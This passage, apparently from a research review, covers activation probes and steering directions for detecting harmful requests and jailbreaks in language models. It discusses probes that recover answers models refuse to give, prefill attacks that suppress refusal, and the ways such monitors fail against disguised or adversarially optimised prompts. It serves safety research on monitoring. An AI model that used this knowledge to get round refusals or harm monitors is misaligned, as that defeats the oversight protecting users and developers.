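Here $d$ is the probability of the answer "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", averaged over true statements, false statements, or false statements with the direction added. If $d$ is −0.6 for false statements, 0.6 for true ones and 0.3 for false ones after steering, the effect is $0.9/1.2 = 0.75$. An effect of 1 means that steering raises $d$ for false statements to its value for true ones.

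Two kinds of probe trained on statements about cities were about equally accurate on the translation statements. In the 13B model, the direction from logistic regression, a standard way to fit a linear probe, had an effect of 0.13, while the difference-in-means direction had an effect of 0.77. In the 70B model, the effects were 0.55 and 0.58, respectively. A direction learned from likely and unlikely text was a poor truth detector overall but had an effect of 0.70 in the 13B model.

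The direction that best measures a property may not be the most effective one for steering the model. Suppose the first entry of an activation is harm plus alarming style, the second is style alone, and the model decides whether to refuse based on the first entry. A probe with weights $(1, -1)$ subtracts the style and measures harm exactly. To raise its reading by 1 along its own direction, we add $(0.5, -0.5)$, which raises the first entry by only 0.5. If harmful and harmless prompts have the same average style, the difference-in-means points along $(1, 0)$. Adding $(1, 0)$ also raises the probe's reading by 1, but it has twice the effect on the model.

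Similarly, the direction in Bosco and Srinivasan's detector read harm well but did not control refusal when they amplified it, so they steered with a difference-in-means direction instead. Kirch and colleagues' MLP probes, by contrast, were better at steering than at reading unfamiliar attacks.

Even when a probe's direction affects the model's behaviour, much of what the probe reads may have no effect on it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split a truth probe for Gemma 2 9B into SAE features. Only about 12% of the features that mattered most to the probe were also among those the model's answer was most sensitive to. Ablating sets of these shared features changed 13% to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers, compared with about 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features.

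### Answers that a model refuses to give

In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) asked whether probes can recover answers that a model declines to give. They used questions with numerical answers, such as the average IQ in a country or the divorce rate in an occupation. Many of these questions have no reliable answer, but the probes only had to predict the number the model would give. Shrivastava and Holtzman obtained those numbers by jailbreaking three chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

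A linear probe predicted the answer the model gave when jailbroken, using activations from a harmless sentence saying that a document describes the country or occupation. For the average IQ of a country, the correlation between predicted and actual answers was above 0.8 across the models. For occupations, correlations in Gemma 2 9B were mostly around 0.7, and some exceeded 0.9. Results were weaker in the two smaller models, and the probes did worse on politicians and invented people than on countries and occupations.

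Shrivastava and Holtzman also trained probes on the base versions of these models, which answer such questions without a jailbreak. Some of these probes predicted the chat models' jailbroken answers about as well as probes trained on the chat models themselves. Chat training seems to have left much of this information in the models but suppressed their tendency to state it directly.

To find out whether the models use the information, the researchers asked them comparison questions, such as which of two occupations has the higher average IQ. The researchers then ranked the items based on the models' answers and compared the ranking with the probe's predictions. In Gemma 2 9B, the correlation was above 0.7 for both the average IQ and the percentage of women in occupations. In the abstract, the researchers take such results to show that the models actively use the information, but in the conclusion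 they say only that the models may use it.

The cautious version is better supported, because the study includes no intervention. Suppose the activation for "surgeon" encodes long training, and the probe learns to estimate IQ from that. The model could use the same fact when it compares occupations, so its comparisons would agree with the probe's estimates even if it didn't use the probe's direction. A stronger test would shift the activation along that direction and check whether the comparisons change. The example about women is also weak evidence about knowledge the model refuses to share, since Gemma 2 9B had refused that question for only 10% of occupations.

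The probes read these answers from a harmless sentence, before anyone had asked for them, so sensitive information in the activations is not a sign of a jailbreak.

### What a high score could mean

A high score from a jailbreak detector could support several different claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The topic is dangerous | Scores are high for both harmful and legitimate requests on the topic, and low for other topics |
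| The model represents the request as harmful | Scores separate harmful from legitimate requests with the same topic and style, and changing the signal changes the model's judgement of harm |
| A jailbreak has suppressed refusal | The model refuses the plain request, the refusal signal is lower in successful attempts than in failed ones, and restoring it brings refusals back |
| The model will give usable harmful help | Scores predict which replies contain correct and useful help, including for unfamiliar attacks |

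Schwarz's probes flagged most of the legitimate requests that shared a topic with a harmful one, so an alarm from them is evidence of little more than the request's topic.

Kwon's study of prefill attacks has evidence for stronger claims. In four small models, prompts that the models complied with under attack had average harm scores of 0.91 to 0.98. Kwon also used XSTest to check whether the probe was just reacting to alarming words in Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Harmless prompts scored 0.21 on average and harmful ones 0.49. The probe therefore responds to more than vocabulary, but it scored these harmful prompts much lower than the phrasing it was trained on, which scored 0.97.

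Kwon then added the harm direction back during the reply. Refusals rose from at most 7% to 48%, compared with 14% for a random direction, so the harm signal can influence refusal. Replacing the whole activation at the start of the reply restored refusal every time, whether the replacement was the average from harmful requests or from harmless ones, so that result reflected general disruption.

Even so, Kwon concludes that this attack works mainly through a model's ordinary tendency to continue a text, so "suppressed refusal" may be the wrong description of it. Kwon blocked attention from the early part of the reply to the opening the attacker had supplied. In a base model without safety training, this cut harmful content from 64% to 25%, while blocking the same amount of attention elsewhere left it at 64%.

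A clear harm signal also may not determine what happens later in the model. *SafeDepth* (2026) studies a system that varies how much computation each token receives. In two examples, a probe at layer 16 strongly marked the prompt as harmful, but changing a single decision at a later layer changed whether the reply was safe.

A jailbroken model can comply with a request without giving usable help, because its answer may be wrong. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) found that jailbreaks could lower the usefulness of a model's answers by up to 91%, with no clear relation between how often an attack succeeded and how useful the answers were. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models, using multiple-choice science questions as a stand-in for harmful tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its usual accuracy on average, while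 the more capable Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% at its highest reasoning effort. A probe trained only to predict compliance would not have learned to detect these losses in accuracy, so its developers would also need to grade the answers.

### What more training data may not fix

A probe cannot detect that a request is harmful from the model's activations if the model has not represented it as harmful. In the word-puzzle jailbreak that Lindsey and colleagues traced, the harm features were nearly inactive until the model had started its reply. Training a probe on more examples of disguised requests could teach it to recognise the disguise, but it might then flag harmless text disguised in the same way.

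*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that refusal rates don't show whether an encoded request has weakened the model's representation of harm or left it intact but unused. The first problem calls for more or better safety data, and the second for repairing the link between that representation and refusal. The paper describes an attempt to settle the question with a probe but withdraws the result. The probe passed a shuffled-label test for 14 encodings, but only two remained after its scores were also compared with those for text the model could not decode.

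Other requests are harmful only because of who sends them and why. Schwarz writes the correct label as

$$H = h(T, I, C),$$

where $T$ is the text, $I$ is the user's intent and $C$ is the context, including whether the user has authorisation. A probe has access to $I$ and $C$ only as far as the text reveals them, so it can't tell an authorised security tester from a criminal who sends the same request. Training on closely matched requests did help Schwarz's probes separate purposes stated in the text, but no amount of such data can reveal a purpose that the text leaves out. An operator would have to verify it in some other way.

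Probes also require access to the model's activations, so a company that receives only text from another developer's model cannot run one itself. A company with access may not have to train a probe from scratch for each new model. Tsatsos found that probes trained on base models kept similar AUCs on two later versions of each, although the harm direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees. Bosco and Srinivasan transferred a direction from Llama to a Mamba model by running the same prompts through both and finding the rotation that best aligned their activations. When labels for the new model were scarce, the transferred direction detected 11.4 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than one trained on those labels alone, at a 5% false positive rate.

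Adversaries who optimise their prompts against a probe can weaken it, even if it works well on ordinary attacks.
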